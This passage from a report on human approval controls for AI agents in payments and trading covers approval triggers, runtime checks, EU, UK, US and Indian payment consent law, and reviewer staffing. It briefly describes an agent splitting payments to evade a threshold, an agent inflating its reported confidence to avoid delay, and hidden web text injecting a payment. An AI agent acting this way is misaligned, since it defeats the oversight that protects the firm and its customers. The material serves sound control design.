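A lower threshold does not solve this. At £10,000, people would need to approve 600 payments a day, ten times as many, and the smallest payments would still go through without approval. The insurer needs a separate limit on their total. If small payments normally come to about £8 million a day, the payment system could hold any further ones once the day's total reaches £10 million and alert a person to find out why. With the double payments, this would cap the day's small payments at £10 million instead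 of £16.2 million. An hourly limit would catch the problem earlier.

### Split payments and running totals

A value trigger also fails when someone splits a large payment. Suppose the insurer owes a builder £500,000 for repairs after a fire. A single payment would wait for approval, but three payments of about £166,667 would each fall below the £250,000 threshold and go out automatically.

A payment can be split into amounts below the approval threshold without anyone intending it. The builder may send three invoices. The agent may also split the payment if it is trying to pay by noon and approvals usually take two hours, much as an agent selling shares might split an order that the system has blocked. A fraudster who knows the threshold would split payments on purpose, and many employees are likely to know it.

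The remedy is a running total for each payee. The payment system adds every new payment to what the insurer has already sent to that payee in a set period, and it applies the £250,000 trigger to the sum:

| Payment to the builder | Amount | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £166,667 | £166,667 | Paid automatically |
| Second | £166,667 | £333,334 | Held for approval |
| Third | £166,666 | £500,000 | Held for approval |

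With a running total, a person sees the second payment before it leaves. This reduces the possible loss from £500,000 to £166,667, the amount of the first payment, which has already gone. If the agent submits all three payments together, the system can add them up first and hold all of them.

The details determine whether this works:

- **Period.** A total that resets at midnight would pass one payment at 11.50 p.m. and another 20 minutes later. A rolling 24 hours closes that gap, but payments on three successive days would still pass. The insurer could add a second total covering 30 days.
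- **Waiting payments.** The total has to include payments that the system has accepted but not yet sent. Otherwise, two sub-agents could each submit £166,667 at the same moment, and each payment would look like the first.
- **Busy payees.** A hospital group that sends 200 invoices of £2,000 a day receives £400,000, so it would trip the trigger every day. Reviewers would soon stop reading those alerts. The hospital group needs a higher total of its own, based on what the insurer normally pays it.
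- **Linked payees.** A fraudster with three companies can receive £166,667 through each. The insurer can combine payees that share an owner, address or bank account, though it won't find every link.

The payment system should keep the running totals, because an agent can miscalculate them and may not remember payments it made in earlier sessions.

### What other triggers catch and miss

The treasurer can add triggers that don't depend on size. No trigger covers every case, but each covers some that the others miss.

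| Trigger | What goes to a person | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Any payment above a set amount | Many small errors, and split payments |
| Running total | Payments that take a payee above a total | Payments spread across unconnected payees |
| New payee | The first payment to an account | Fraud by a known payee |
| Irreversibility | Actions nobody can undo | Harmful sequences of reversible steps |
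| Departure from mandate | Actions outside the recorded limits | Bad decisions inside the limits |
| Model confidence | Actions about which the agent reports doubt | Confident mistakes |

#### New payees

The new-payee trigger catches a common fraud in which a criminal imitates a supplier and sends new bank details. It applies to payments of any size, including a £4,000 payment that a value trigger would miss. As with the manufacturer's suppliers, the trigger works only if the insurer identifies payees by account number rather than name.

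A patient criminal can get past the new-account trigger by first sending a genuine-looking invoice for £60. Once the reviewer approves that payment, the account counts as known, and the criminal sends an invoice for £9,500. The insurer can respond by treating an account as new for its first three months, or until an employee has confirmed it by phone. The trigger does not protect against a real garage that bills for repairs it never made.

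#### Irreversibility

Approval matters most when nobody can undo the action. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework includes reversibility both as a risk factor and as a factor that may determine how closely people are involved. But an instant transfer of £50 is about as irreversible as one of £5 million, so using irreversibility as the only trigger would send nearly all 6,000 payments to people for approval.

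Reversibility works better for sorting the agent's other actions. A payment that has been prepared can be canceled until someone releases it, so the agent can prepare payments without approval. Sending a legal settlement offer to a claimant usually can't be undone, so it may need approval whatever its value. Some reversible steps also lead to an irreversible one. If the agent enters a wrong account number, an employee can correct it before the next payment run but not after, so the insurer should consider the payments that could follow when deciding whether a change of account number needs approval.

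#### Departures from the mandate

If the agent's mandate covers payments to garages, builders and hospitals until 31 December, a person must approve a payment to a law firm or one made on 2 January. The payment system can check precisely whether a payment falls outside the mandate, and this trigger also catches odd actions that nobody predicted. It does not catch a foolish payment inside the mandate, such as paying an inflated bill from a known garage.

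The insurer also has to decide which departures from the mandate reviewers can approve. If they can approve any departure, they can gradually rewrite the mandate, in effect, without the treasurer's agreement, for example by approving payments to the law firm every week. The insurer could let reviewers approve a single exception and require the treasurer to change the mandate if the same exception comes up again. Some limits, such as the ban on the agent approving its own payments, should allow no exceptions.

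#### Model confidence

The FSB notes that developers can design a system to report its confidence or to ask for human feedback in specific situations. This takes little effort and may be useful when an invoice is blurred or two claims have similar numbers.

A language model's confidence score is the weakest basis for releasing money. The score is not necessarily a measured error rate, and a well-forged invoice may score very high because nothing about it looks wrong. Even if the score is accurate, an agent that is 99% confident in each of the 5,400 small payments it makes a day will get 54 of them wrong, which comes to £81,000 a day at an average of £1,500 each.

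An agent may also report high confidence when low confidence would delay a task, particularly if its developers trained it to complete tasks quickly. The insurer should therefore use the confidence score only to send additional payments for human approval. A high score should never release a payment that another trigger has held.

#### Combining them

Suppose the running totals add 25 payments a day to the 60 large ones, payments to new accounts add about 120 (2% of the remaining payments), and departures from the mandate add 15. The insurer then needs enough reviewers to approve about 220 payments a day, or 3.7% of the total. That is a large increase from 60, but most of the additional payments have a specific reason for suspicion. The reviewer should see that reason, such as "New account, created yesterday", rather than just "approval required", so that she knows where to look.

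To find errors in the payments that none of these triggers stops, the treasurer can have a random sample checked, which neither the agent nor a fraudster can predict. The FSB describes similar spot checks on the outputs of generative AI. If 1% of the small payments are wrong, a daily sample of 60 has about a 45% chance of including at least one of them. Over five days, the sample grows to 300 payments and the chance rises to about 95%. An employee could check the payments after the money has left, so none would be delayed. The sample would probably miss a single rare fraud, but it would be good at finding a fault that affects many payments.

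The FSB also describes triggers that move an agent from one form of oversight to another as its performance changes. The treasurer could set the threshold at £10,000 for the agent's first month and raise it to £250,000 if the weekly samples are clean. If the error rate later exceeds 1%, the threshold could return to £10,000 automatically. She should set these rules in advance, since a department with a long queue of payments will find reasons to raise the threshold.

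### From authorisation to record in SAFR

A list of triggers works only if a system checks each action against it. On 3 July 2026, Singapore's MAS, together with financial institutions and financial technology companies, published an industry white paper on how to do this while an agent is working, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the paper neither sets nor anticipates supervisory expectations. A Singapore bank can therefore choose not to follow SAFR, but it will still have to follow the separate AI risk guidelines that MAS proposed in November 2025 once they are final.

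SAFR is for agents that take actions themselves rather than only recommend them. Fintech News Singapore gives payments, trading orders and credit approvals as examples. The SAFR paper assumes that agents increasingly work at a speed "beyond practical human intervention", as Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* puts it. It uses checkpoints to keep the agent within limits the firm set beforehand. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes this as a shift from overseeing models to controlling the moment when an agent acts. Brokers have checked share orders at that moment for years, and US law requires it. SAFR extends the same idea to payments and credit.

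Applied to the insurer, the sequence would run as follows. The amounts and the builder come from the example above.

1. **Authorise.** The insurer records what the agent may do before it starts work. The agent may pay known garages, builders and hospitals for approved claims until 31 December, with the three groups of actions and all the triggers attached.
2. **Check.** The agent proposes to pay the builder £166,667. Before the proposal can reach the bank, software compares it with the mandate, the list of accounts and the running total. The payment passes.
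3. **Escalate.** The agent proposes the second payment, which would bring the total to £333,334. The software holds it and sends it to a reviewer with the invoice and the reason for the hold. She can approve or reject it. A forbidden action never gets this far, because the software refuses it at the check.
4. **Record.** The software stores the decision, and only then does the payment go to the bank. The record lets the insurer review the payment later and put things right if the result was not what it intended.

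Fintech News Singapore describes a framework in which firms record decisions before the agent acts. If the insurer builds its payment system to require that record, a payment that skipped the check will have no record, so the system will block it. If the system wrote its log afterwards, it would send the unchecked payment, and someone would have to notice the missing record later.

The check should run in separate software that the agent cannot change. The insurer's check could be fairly simple, since comparing an amount with a limit does not require AI. Using a second AI model to judge whether a proposed payment is sensible could help catch inflated bills, which fixed limits miss, but a forged invoice that gets past the first model may also get past the second. The second model should therefore be able to hold a payment but not release one.

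Even with all four steps in place, the system should run the check again after a reviewer approves a payment, using the running total at that time, because someone may have made the same payment while it was waiting. For example, the agent proposes the second payment at 10 a.m. and the reviewer approves it at 3 p.m. In between, an employee who has had a call from the angry builder pays him manually. If the system acts on the approval alone, the builder receives the money twice.

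The approval should also cover one exact payment, with its account number, amount and date. If the agent changes any of these, it needs a new approval. If the reviewer has not replied by the deadline, the payment should go to a second named person and stay on hold until someone decides. If the payment were instead released after a few hours, as some firms will prefer so that suppliers don't complain, an agent could get any payment through by proposing it when reviewers are away, such as late on a Friday afternoon.

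## When an agent pays on a customer's behalf

At the insurer, employees approve payments of the company's own money, and the company decides which ones they see. When a consumer lets an agent shop for her, she is the one who approves payments, and European law already requires her to approve most of those she makes online. Lawmakers wrote those rules for a person holding a phone or card. If an agent pays while she is asleep, it isn't clear whether her bank may accept the payment, or who loses the money if the agent bought the wrong thing.

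### One approval for one amount and one payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), and the British regulations based on it, require banks to apply strong customer authentication when a customer orders an electronic payment. She must supply at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the bank must also link her approval to a specific amount and payee. If she approves €429 to a shop and the shop tries to take €449, her approval doesn't cover the higher amount.

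In effect, the law requires pre-execution approval by the customer. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* points out that an agent has no fingerprint to give. The agent could hold the customer's password and a key from her phone, but the bank would then learn only that the agent has them. The customer also has a legal duty to keep her credentials safe.

An agent can therefore pay without her only if the payment qualifies for an exemption or falls outside the rule. These are the main routes, with the EU's amounts (Britain sets its own in pounds):

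| Route | Condition | Use to a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small amounts | Up to €30 online, until payments since the last authentication pass €100 in total or five in number | Cheap single items |
| Trusted payees | The customer has put the payee on a list at her bank | Repeat orders from a known shop |
| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee, after she authenticates the first | Subscriptions |
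| Low-risk payments | Up to €500, if the payment provider's fraud rate is low enough | Many purchases, if the provider agrees |
| Merchant-initiated payments | The shop triggers the payment under a mandate she gave it | Orders the shop itself starts |

A bank can require authentication even when an exemption is available, so an agent can't count on being exempt. Companies that use secure corporate payment systems have a separate exemption, which may cover the manufacturer's agent that pays suppliers.

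Merchant-initiated payments have no ceiling, which makes that route attractive. However, Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, concludes that an agent's purchase does not meet the definition in the EU's planned new rules. If the customer told her agent to buy something, she triggered the payment, not the shop. Her mandate also usually goes to the agent, whereas the definition requires one given to the shop. The technical standard for online card payments lets the sender label a request made without the cardholder as "Other payment", but Berryman notes that this label only records what the sender thinks the payment is.

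### The new European package and Britain's plans

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a regulation and a new directive. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still has to vote. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to the software vendor Finologee, so banks are unlikely to have to follow it before late 2028.

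The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April keeps strong authentication and the link to one amount and payee, but several changes would affect agents.

Banks would have to let customers set spending limits, per payment or per period, and would have to refuse any payment that exceeded them. If a customer raised a limit remotely, the increase would take effect after four hours unless she had opted out of the delay. She could give her agent a separate card with a €450 limit. The bank would enforce the limit whatever the agent did, but the limit wouldn't control what the agent bought.

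A shop could also request recurring bank transfers of varying amounts without new authentication each time. The customer and the shop would first have to agree how often the shop can collect and how much, and the bank would authenticate the customer when she set this up. This could suit an agent that reorders groceries from one supermarket, but not an agent that compares ten supermarkets.

Some companies are licensed to start payments from bank accounts held with other firms. The text would forbid them to change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment. An agent provider with this licence could carry out an order the customer had already agreed to, but couldn't switch to a cheaper shop after getting consent.

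The European Banking Authority would have a year to draft new exemptions, using criteria such as fraud risk, amount and whether the payer is a consumer. If the EU wants to exempt agents acting under a mandate, this is probably the easiest place to do it.

Britain is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the FCA committed to considering whether agent payments need new or changed regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). It is working with the Treasury on the wider payment rules, according to Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. By October the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

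Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators might split authorisation into two stages. If a customer gives her agent £100 a month to spend, the first stage would establish that she approved the budget and what she approved it for. The second would check each purchase against those terms, and the company deploying the agent might take some responsibility for that check. This would resemble a firm's mandate with automatic controls, except that the customer would write the mandate and several companies would share the controls.

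Banks have been cautious about asking for rules. In *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), UK Finance, which represents some 300 firms, named liability as a key uncertainty but warned against premature guidance. It saw merit in making some payment regulations more flexible. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, asks whether the Consumer Duty might oblige firms to accommodate agent payments if customers want them. The FCA's November page makes that less likely because it leaves firms room to refuse such payments. Albu reports that a firm that does accept them should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer consented to and what the agent may do.

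### In the United States, giving access usually means giving authority

The United States has no general rule like strong customer authentication. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, but it mostly governs who bears a loss after it has happened.

*12 C.F.R. Part 205* (now Part 1005) defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. If a thief uses a consumer's debit card, she loses at most $50 provided she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, but she may lose more if she waits. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave the card or code to, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement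 I to Part 205*, gives a family member as an example. If she lends her brother her card to withdraw $100 and he takes $600, she bears the whole $600.

The law firm Goodwin applies the same reasoning to software in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). It says that if a consumer hands over credentials so that an agent can pay, the law presumes that she authorised the agent's transfers, even those she did not intend. Goodwin considers the dispute between customer and bank largely settled and sees more risk in disputes between customers and the platforms that run agents.

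The Consumer Bankers Association, however, concluded after a symposium with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates that it is unclear how the existing rules apply to agents. The doubt is reasonable because the exception concerns a "person" with access, and an agent isn't one, although the company that runs it is. The rule also defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use (CFPB). If the bank issues a token that only the agent can use, the customer may not have handed over an access device.

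The agent's provider could also have duties. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* count a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide transfers. A provider that gives customers a payment code for their agents might therefore have to investigate errors and refund unauthorised transfers, as a bank does.

Credit cards come under a different law, which caps a customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50 and lets her dispute charges for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that shoppers' grounds for disputing an agent's purchase therefore depend on which card it used. Few customers will consider this difference when they connect a card to an agent.

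### India gives the customer a day to object

India requires an extra authentication step when a customer registers a recurring payment mandate. A merchant can then collect up to ₹15,000 at a time without repeating that step, or up to ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills. The card issuer must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment, which goes ahead unless she stops it.

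The Reserve Bank of India wrote these rules for subscriptions and bills. An agent could use them for a weekly order from one grocer, where a day's notice does no harm. They don't suit an agent looking for a cheap flight, because the fare may disappear within the hour and the customer may never have paid that airline before. A notice period could still be useful for other purchases that can wait, if the customer would rather be able to veto them than have to approve each one.

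### How a signed mandate works

Several companies are developing ways for an agent to prove what its customer allowed. Google launched one of these methods, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025, and its standardisation has moved to working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed mandates, a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for what it may pay.

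If the customer is present, she sees the final basket and price and signs for exactly that. If she will be absent, she signs "open" mandates with limits, and the agent fills in the details later:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates from her request, for example a freestanding dishwasher for at most €450 from either of two named shops, by Sunday.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her the limits and obtains her signature. This screen must run on ordinary code, because a language model might misstate what she is signing.
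3. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so that another agent can't use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
4. The agent chooses a dishwasher, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the item and price.
5. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that one checkout, and sends them with the customer's open ones.
6. The shop checks the basket against the checkout limits. The company that supplies the card details, such as a bank or a digital wallet, checks the payment limits. If a check fails, the purchase stops.

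Each closed mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the checkout. If the shop changes the price from €429 to €449, the hash no longer matches. European law similarly ties an approval to a specific amount, and also to a specific payee. But in AP2's absent mode, the agent signs the final amount and the customer has approved only a maximum and a choice of shops, which is hard to reconcile with that law. AP2's present mode fits European law much better, but according to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace it.

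The checks address a problem that banks have raised. PYMNTS describes a bank that can see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Under AP2, the bank can check a signed payment limit, but it won't necessarily know which dishwasher she wanted, because the agent must show each party only the limits that party needs.

Nobody can check a purchase against a wish that the mandate leaves out. If the customer wanted a quiet machine, the agent has to translate "quiet" into a maximum noise level. If it doesn't, a loud machine passes every check. The agent could also write €4,500 instead of €450 in the draft. The trusted surface would display the wrong figure exactly as written, and the customer might sign without reading it.

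AP2 has two further weak points. First, a verifier may accept a signature from an agent provider on a trusted list instead of the customer's, and the evidence of her consent is then only as reliable as that provider's records. Second, AP2 relies on the agent to obey the rule that stops it from buying two dishwashers with one permission, which forbids it to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. A cautious bank should therefore keep its own list of mandates that the agent has already used.

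### The same dishwasher bought three ways

Suppose the customer approves the purchase at checkout. The agent finds a dishwasher for €429. She sees the item, shop and price, and confirms with her fingerprint. The next day she finds the same model at another shop for €379. In Europe and the United States, she has no claim against her bank, because she authorised the payment. She can usually return the dishwasher within 14 days if she bought it online in the EU or Britain, while American customers depend mainly on the shop's policy. If the shop sends a broken machine, she can claim against the shop, as she could without an agent.

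In the second version she signs the open mandate, and while she is asleep the agent pays €445 for a dishwasher that meets every limit but is far too loud for her flat. In the United States she probably bears the cost, because she gave the agent access and it stayed within its authority. European law is less clear. Her bank will argue that the mandate was her consent. She can reply that the law recognises consent in the form she agreed with her bank, whereas she agreed this mandate with an agent provider. The bank has the better argument only if it had agreed to accept such mandates. She can still return the dishwasher, but she might have no such right if the agent had booked a hotel for the wrong weekend.

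In the third version, hidden text on a web page manipulates the agent into paying €620 to a third shop. AP2's checks should block the payment because both the price and the shop are outside the limits. But if the agent has her ordinary card number and the shop doesn't check mandates, the payment may go through. She never consented to €620, so in Europe she can argue that the payment was unauthorised and that her bank must refund it, normally by the end of the next business day. The bank may argue that giving the agent her card details was gross negligence, which can make a customer liable for the full loss. That defence fails if the bank didn't require strong authentication, because she is then liable for an unauthorised payment only if she acted fraudulently. A European bank that waives authentication for agents therefore takes on much of the risk of unauthorised payments by them.

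If the same figures were in dollars and she used an American debit card, she would probably lose the full $620, including the $170 above her limit. With a credit card, her liability would depend on whether giving the agent the card also gave it apparent authority to spend more, meaning authority an outsider would reasonably infer.

| Purchase | EU and UK | US debit card | US credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
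| Approved at checkout | Customer, with a right to return most goods | Customer | Customer, unless the goods aren't as agreed |
| Within the mandate | Unsettled; depends on whether the bank had agreed to accept the mandate | Probably the customer | Probably the customer, unless the goods aren't as agreed |
| Outside the mandate | Probably the bank at first, unless it proves gross negligence after strong authentication | Probably the customer, until she tells the bank to stop the agent | Unsettled; at most $50 for her if the use was unauthorised |

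The table covers only whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. Either may then try to recover money from the agent's provider, and a New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS thinks providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give the company best able to fix the agent a reason to do so. But it would be unfair to a provider whose agent presented a valid mandate that a shop failed to check. AP2's signed mandates and receipts could help show which party made the mistake, although the specification leaves others to resolve disputes.

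The rules on scam refunds also leave gaps when an agent pays. Britain requires payment firms to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending bank transfers, unless the victim was grossly negligent. UK Finance says it is unclear how using an agent affects the test for gross negligence. It is also unclear whether the scheme applies when the fraudster deceives only the agent. The EU package adds a refund right for customers deceived by someone impersonating their bank, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, and it would be similarly unclear whether that right applies when only the agent is deceived.

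New consumer law may fill some of these gaps. Chargeflow, which sells software for payment disputes, reports that the EU's Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, has an article on consumer contracts that AI agents make. It would require settings that let consumers control their agents. Chargeflow also reports that Visa added duties for agent platforms to its rules in October but did not add separate rules for disputes.

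### Fresh approval or a standing mandate

The main argument for approving every payment is that it helps prevent fraud. According to the Council's text, the European Commission's evaluation of PSD2 found that strong authentication was highly successful in reducing fraud. In August 2024 the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that fraud rates on card payments were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not apply. Cross-border payments are riskier for other reasons too, so authentication doesn't explain the whole difference. Fresh approval also makes the law simpler, as in the dishwasher example, because hardly anyone disputes who authorised a payment when the customer saw and confirmed the price.

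Requiring a customer's approval removes much of the reason to have an agent. A customer who wants a concert ticket the moment it goes on sale may be asleep or in a meeting, and unable to approve the purchase. Pinsent Masons reports that Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has said relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

Repeated requests also get less attention. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning. Attackers take advantage of this. In 2022 an attacker with a stolen password sent an Uber contractor repeated login requests until the contractor accepted one. Neither case involved purchases, and a price is more interesting than a security warning, but a customer whose agent asks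 her to approve 40 purchases a month will probably read the fortieth request less carefully than the first.

There is little evidence on what consumers want. About a quarter of British consumers trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, according to the Mills Review as reported in the *AI Adoption Plan* from GoCardless, which sells bank payment services. But trusting software for advice is different from letting it spend money. Direct debits are better evidence, since millions of people already let companies collect varying amounts without asking each time, though they have strong refund rights when they do. The EU package would give customers similar protection for merchant-initiated payments, but without the unconditional refund, and a mandate on a US debit card gives even less protection. People who accept standing mandates for their electricity bills may not accept them with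 these weaker protections.

A standing mandate makes most sense where the possible loss is small and the customer can return what the agent buys. With a £100 monthly budget that the bank enforces, she can lose at most £1,200 a year, even if she never looks at a statement. The agent should wait for her approval before it buys from a shop she has never used, buys something she can't return or spends more than the budget allows. She would then get perhaps three or four requests a month instead of 40.

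## How many actions people can review

A shopper can cope with four approval requests a month. The insurer's treasury agent proposes 6,000 payments a day, and a trading agent may propose that many orders in two minutes. A firm should work out how many reviewers it needs before it promises that people will approve an agent's actions.

### Staffing the treasury agent

The basic sum is:

reviewers needed = reviews per day × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

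Suppose a proper review takes four minutes, enough time to open the invoice, compare it with the claim and check the account. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer might spend six hours on reviews and the rest on breaks, meetings and phone calls, so she can review 90 payments. The last column assumes that holidays, illness and training take up 15% of working days.

| Payments that people review | Reviews a day | Reviewers | With cover for absence |
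|---|---|---|---|
| Above £250,000 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Above £10,000 | 600 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 6,000 | 67 | 79 |

If each reviewer costs £50,000 a year, the 79 cost just under £4 million, or about £2.60 for each of 1.5 million payments. An insurer that pays out £94.5 million a day could afford to have people review every payment, but it would need many of the staff it had hoped to replace with the agent.

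An examiner can also use the formula to calculate how much time reviewers have for each payment. If a firm says that nine people approve all 6,000 payments, each payment gets about 32 seconds. The examiner can then ask what a reviewer can check in that time.

### Why a busy team falls behind

Seven reviewers who can handle 630 payments a day can still fall behind when they receive 600, because payments don't arrive evenly and reviewers can't use spare time in the morning to review payments that arrive in the afternoon. A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has six spare minutes an hour, so she needs two hours to clear a backlog of 12 minutes' work. If she were busy 50% of the time, she would need 24 minutes.

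For one reviewer, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review starts. If *u* is the share of her productive time that reviews take up, the wait is the length of a review multiplied by *u* ÷ (1 − *u*). The formula assumes that payments arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. These are long-run averages:

| Payments a day | Share of time in use | Average wait |
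|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 72 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 81 | 90% | 36 minutes |
| 87 | 97% | 116 minutes |

Increasing the number of payments from 81 to 87 adds 7% to the work but more than triples the wait. If every review took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still more than triple.

Payments wait less when a team shares one queue, because each payment goes to whoever is free first. On the same assumptions, with 600 payments a day, the average wait is about 10 minutes with seven reviewers and under two minutes with eight. The eighth reviewer would look idle for part of every hour, so a manager may well remove her to save money.

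Peaks do more damage because reviewers have little spare capacity to clear the backlog. Suppose a storm doubles the number of claims for one day, and the agent sends 1,200 payments for review. Seven reviewers finish 630 that day and leave 570. They can review only 30 extra payments on an ordinary day, so they need 19 working days to catch up. Someone will suggest reviewing faster long before then. The insurer should decide in advance which staff it can borrow from other departments and which payments can wait.

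### Orders at market speed

For trading, Little's law is more useful. It states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If an agent sends 50 orders a second and each waits 30 seconds for approval, 1,500 orders are under review at any moment. If one person reviews each order for the full 30 seconds, the firm needs 1,500 reviewers working at once.

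Real systems reach such speeds. EU law treats an average of four messages a second across a venue's instruments as one sign of high-frequency trading. Reviewing each message for thirty seconds at that rate would keep 120 people busy at once. Reviewing ten orders a second, India's registration threshold, would take 300 people. Knight Capital made about 1,500 trades a second on the morning of its failure, so about 44,000 trades would have been under review at any moment.

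Prices also move while an order waits. Price changes grow roughly with the square root of time, so a share that typically moves 2% in a day moves about 0.07% in 30 seconds, or 3 cents on a $40 share. For the fund selling 5,000 shares at a time, that comes to about $150 per order, and the fund gains from the delay about as often as it loses.

A market maker, a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, can't count on that balance. Suppose its bid is $39.99 when the price drops to $39.96. Its agent proposes a lower bid, but while the change waits for approval, faster traders sell to the firm at $39.99. If the price rises instead, nobody sells to the firm, so the delay earns nothing to offset that loss. Thirty-second approval therefore wouldn't work for this business, however many reviewers it had.

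*Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, predicts that people will struggle to approve an AI's investment recommendation while the trade is most valuable, because competitors using AI will spot the same opportunity. It still advises brokers and advisers to have a qualified professional evaluate AI-generated advice before acting on it, with a second sign-off in sensitive cases. A firm that follows this advice will miss some trades, but its clients may reasonably prefer that.

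### Trading decisions slow enough to review

Many trading decisions leave plenty of time for a person to review them. If a fund rebalances 150 holdings once a quarter and a reviewer spends four minutes on each order, the review takes ten hours, which is less than two days' work. A dealer may spend an hour negotiating the sale of a $20 million block of shares, so five minutes of review adds little delay. A change of strategy might come up once a day or once a month, and it deserves far more than four minutes of review.

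Infrequent reviews can catch losses that build gradually. Debevoise describes a Reddit user who let ChatGPT manage a portfolio of very small companies. The portfolio was nearly 30% ahead of the S&P 500 at first, but it was about 24% behind by the twelfth week and later about 35% behind. This is only one person's experiment, but anyone who had checked the portfolio every Friday would have had several chances to stop the trading.

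People can often review the larger decision behind a stream of orders even when they can't review each order. Knight's millions of trades came from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. Three people spending thirty seconds on each customer order could have kept up, but they would have approved every one because the fault was in Knight's router, not in the customer orders.

A large international bank in an FSB case study has divided the work similarly. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day across the bank's transactions and digital channels. Reviewing each signal for one second would take about 3,700 people. Instead, an agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and the fraud team approves every new rule before it goes live. The system has helped write or update three quarters of the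 bank's card fraud rules, and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. The case study does not separate the effect of the human approvals from that of the agent, so it is better evidence that people can keep up with the rules than that their approval improves them.

### What firms say they do now

Few firms have had to solve the staffing problem yet, because few let agents trade or pay. The best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey carried out with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these results for the full survey:

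| What firms reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Use agents to support people's decisions | 80% |
| Have agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Have agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Have agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even including plans for the coming year.

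The numbers are small and self-reported, and 2% of 105 firms is about two firms. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part, not the whole industry. Still, more than twice as many respondents had agents that acted within rules as had agents that waited for approval. British firms that let agents act seem to rely more on limits than on human reviewers.

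Another survey appears to contradict this one. According to Banking Dive, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. That implies about 58% of firms have autonomous agents, compared with 2% in Britain. Banking Dive does not describe the sample or define autonomy. If the term covers any agent that acts within set rules, much of the gap disappears, because 46% of the British respondents had such agents. The 93% figure is therefore not proof that firms have given up human approval.

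Other evidence fits the British results better. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the industry's five most common uses of AI were in the back office. The most common was process automation, with 79% of respondents at the pilot stage or beyond. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) reports that traders don't expect agents to do their job soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders may be biased on this question, because their own jobs are at stake.

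Human approval looks manageable in 2026 partly because agents propose so few trades and payments. That number could grow within a year or two, and a firm that plans its reviews around today's volumes may then have only enough review capacity for a pilot.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

Some officials, including Breeden, doubt that firms can rely on a person to approve every action. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought retaining overall accountability was more important. The Singapore white paper SAFR starts from a similar doubt about whether people can review actions quickly enough.

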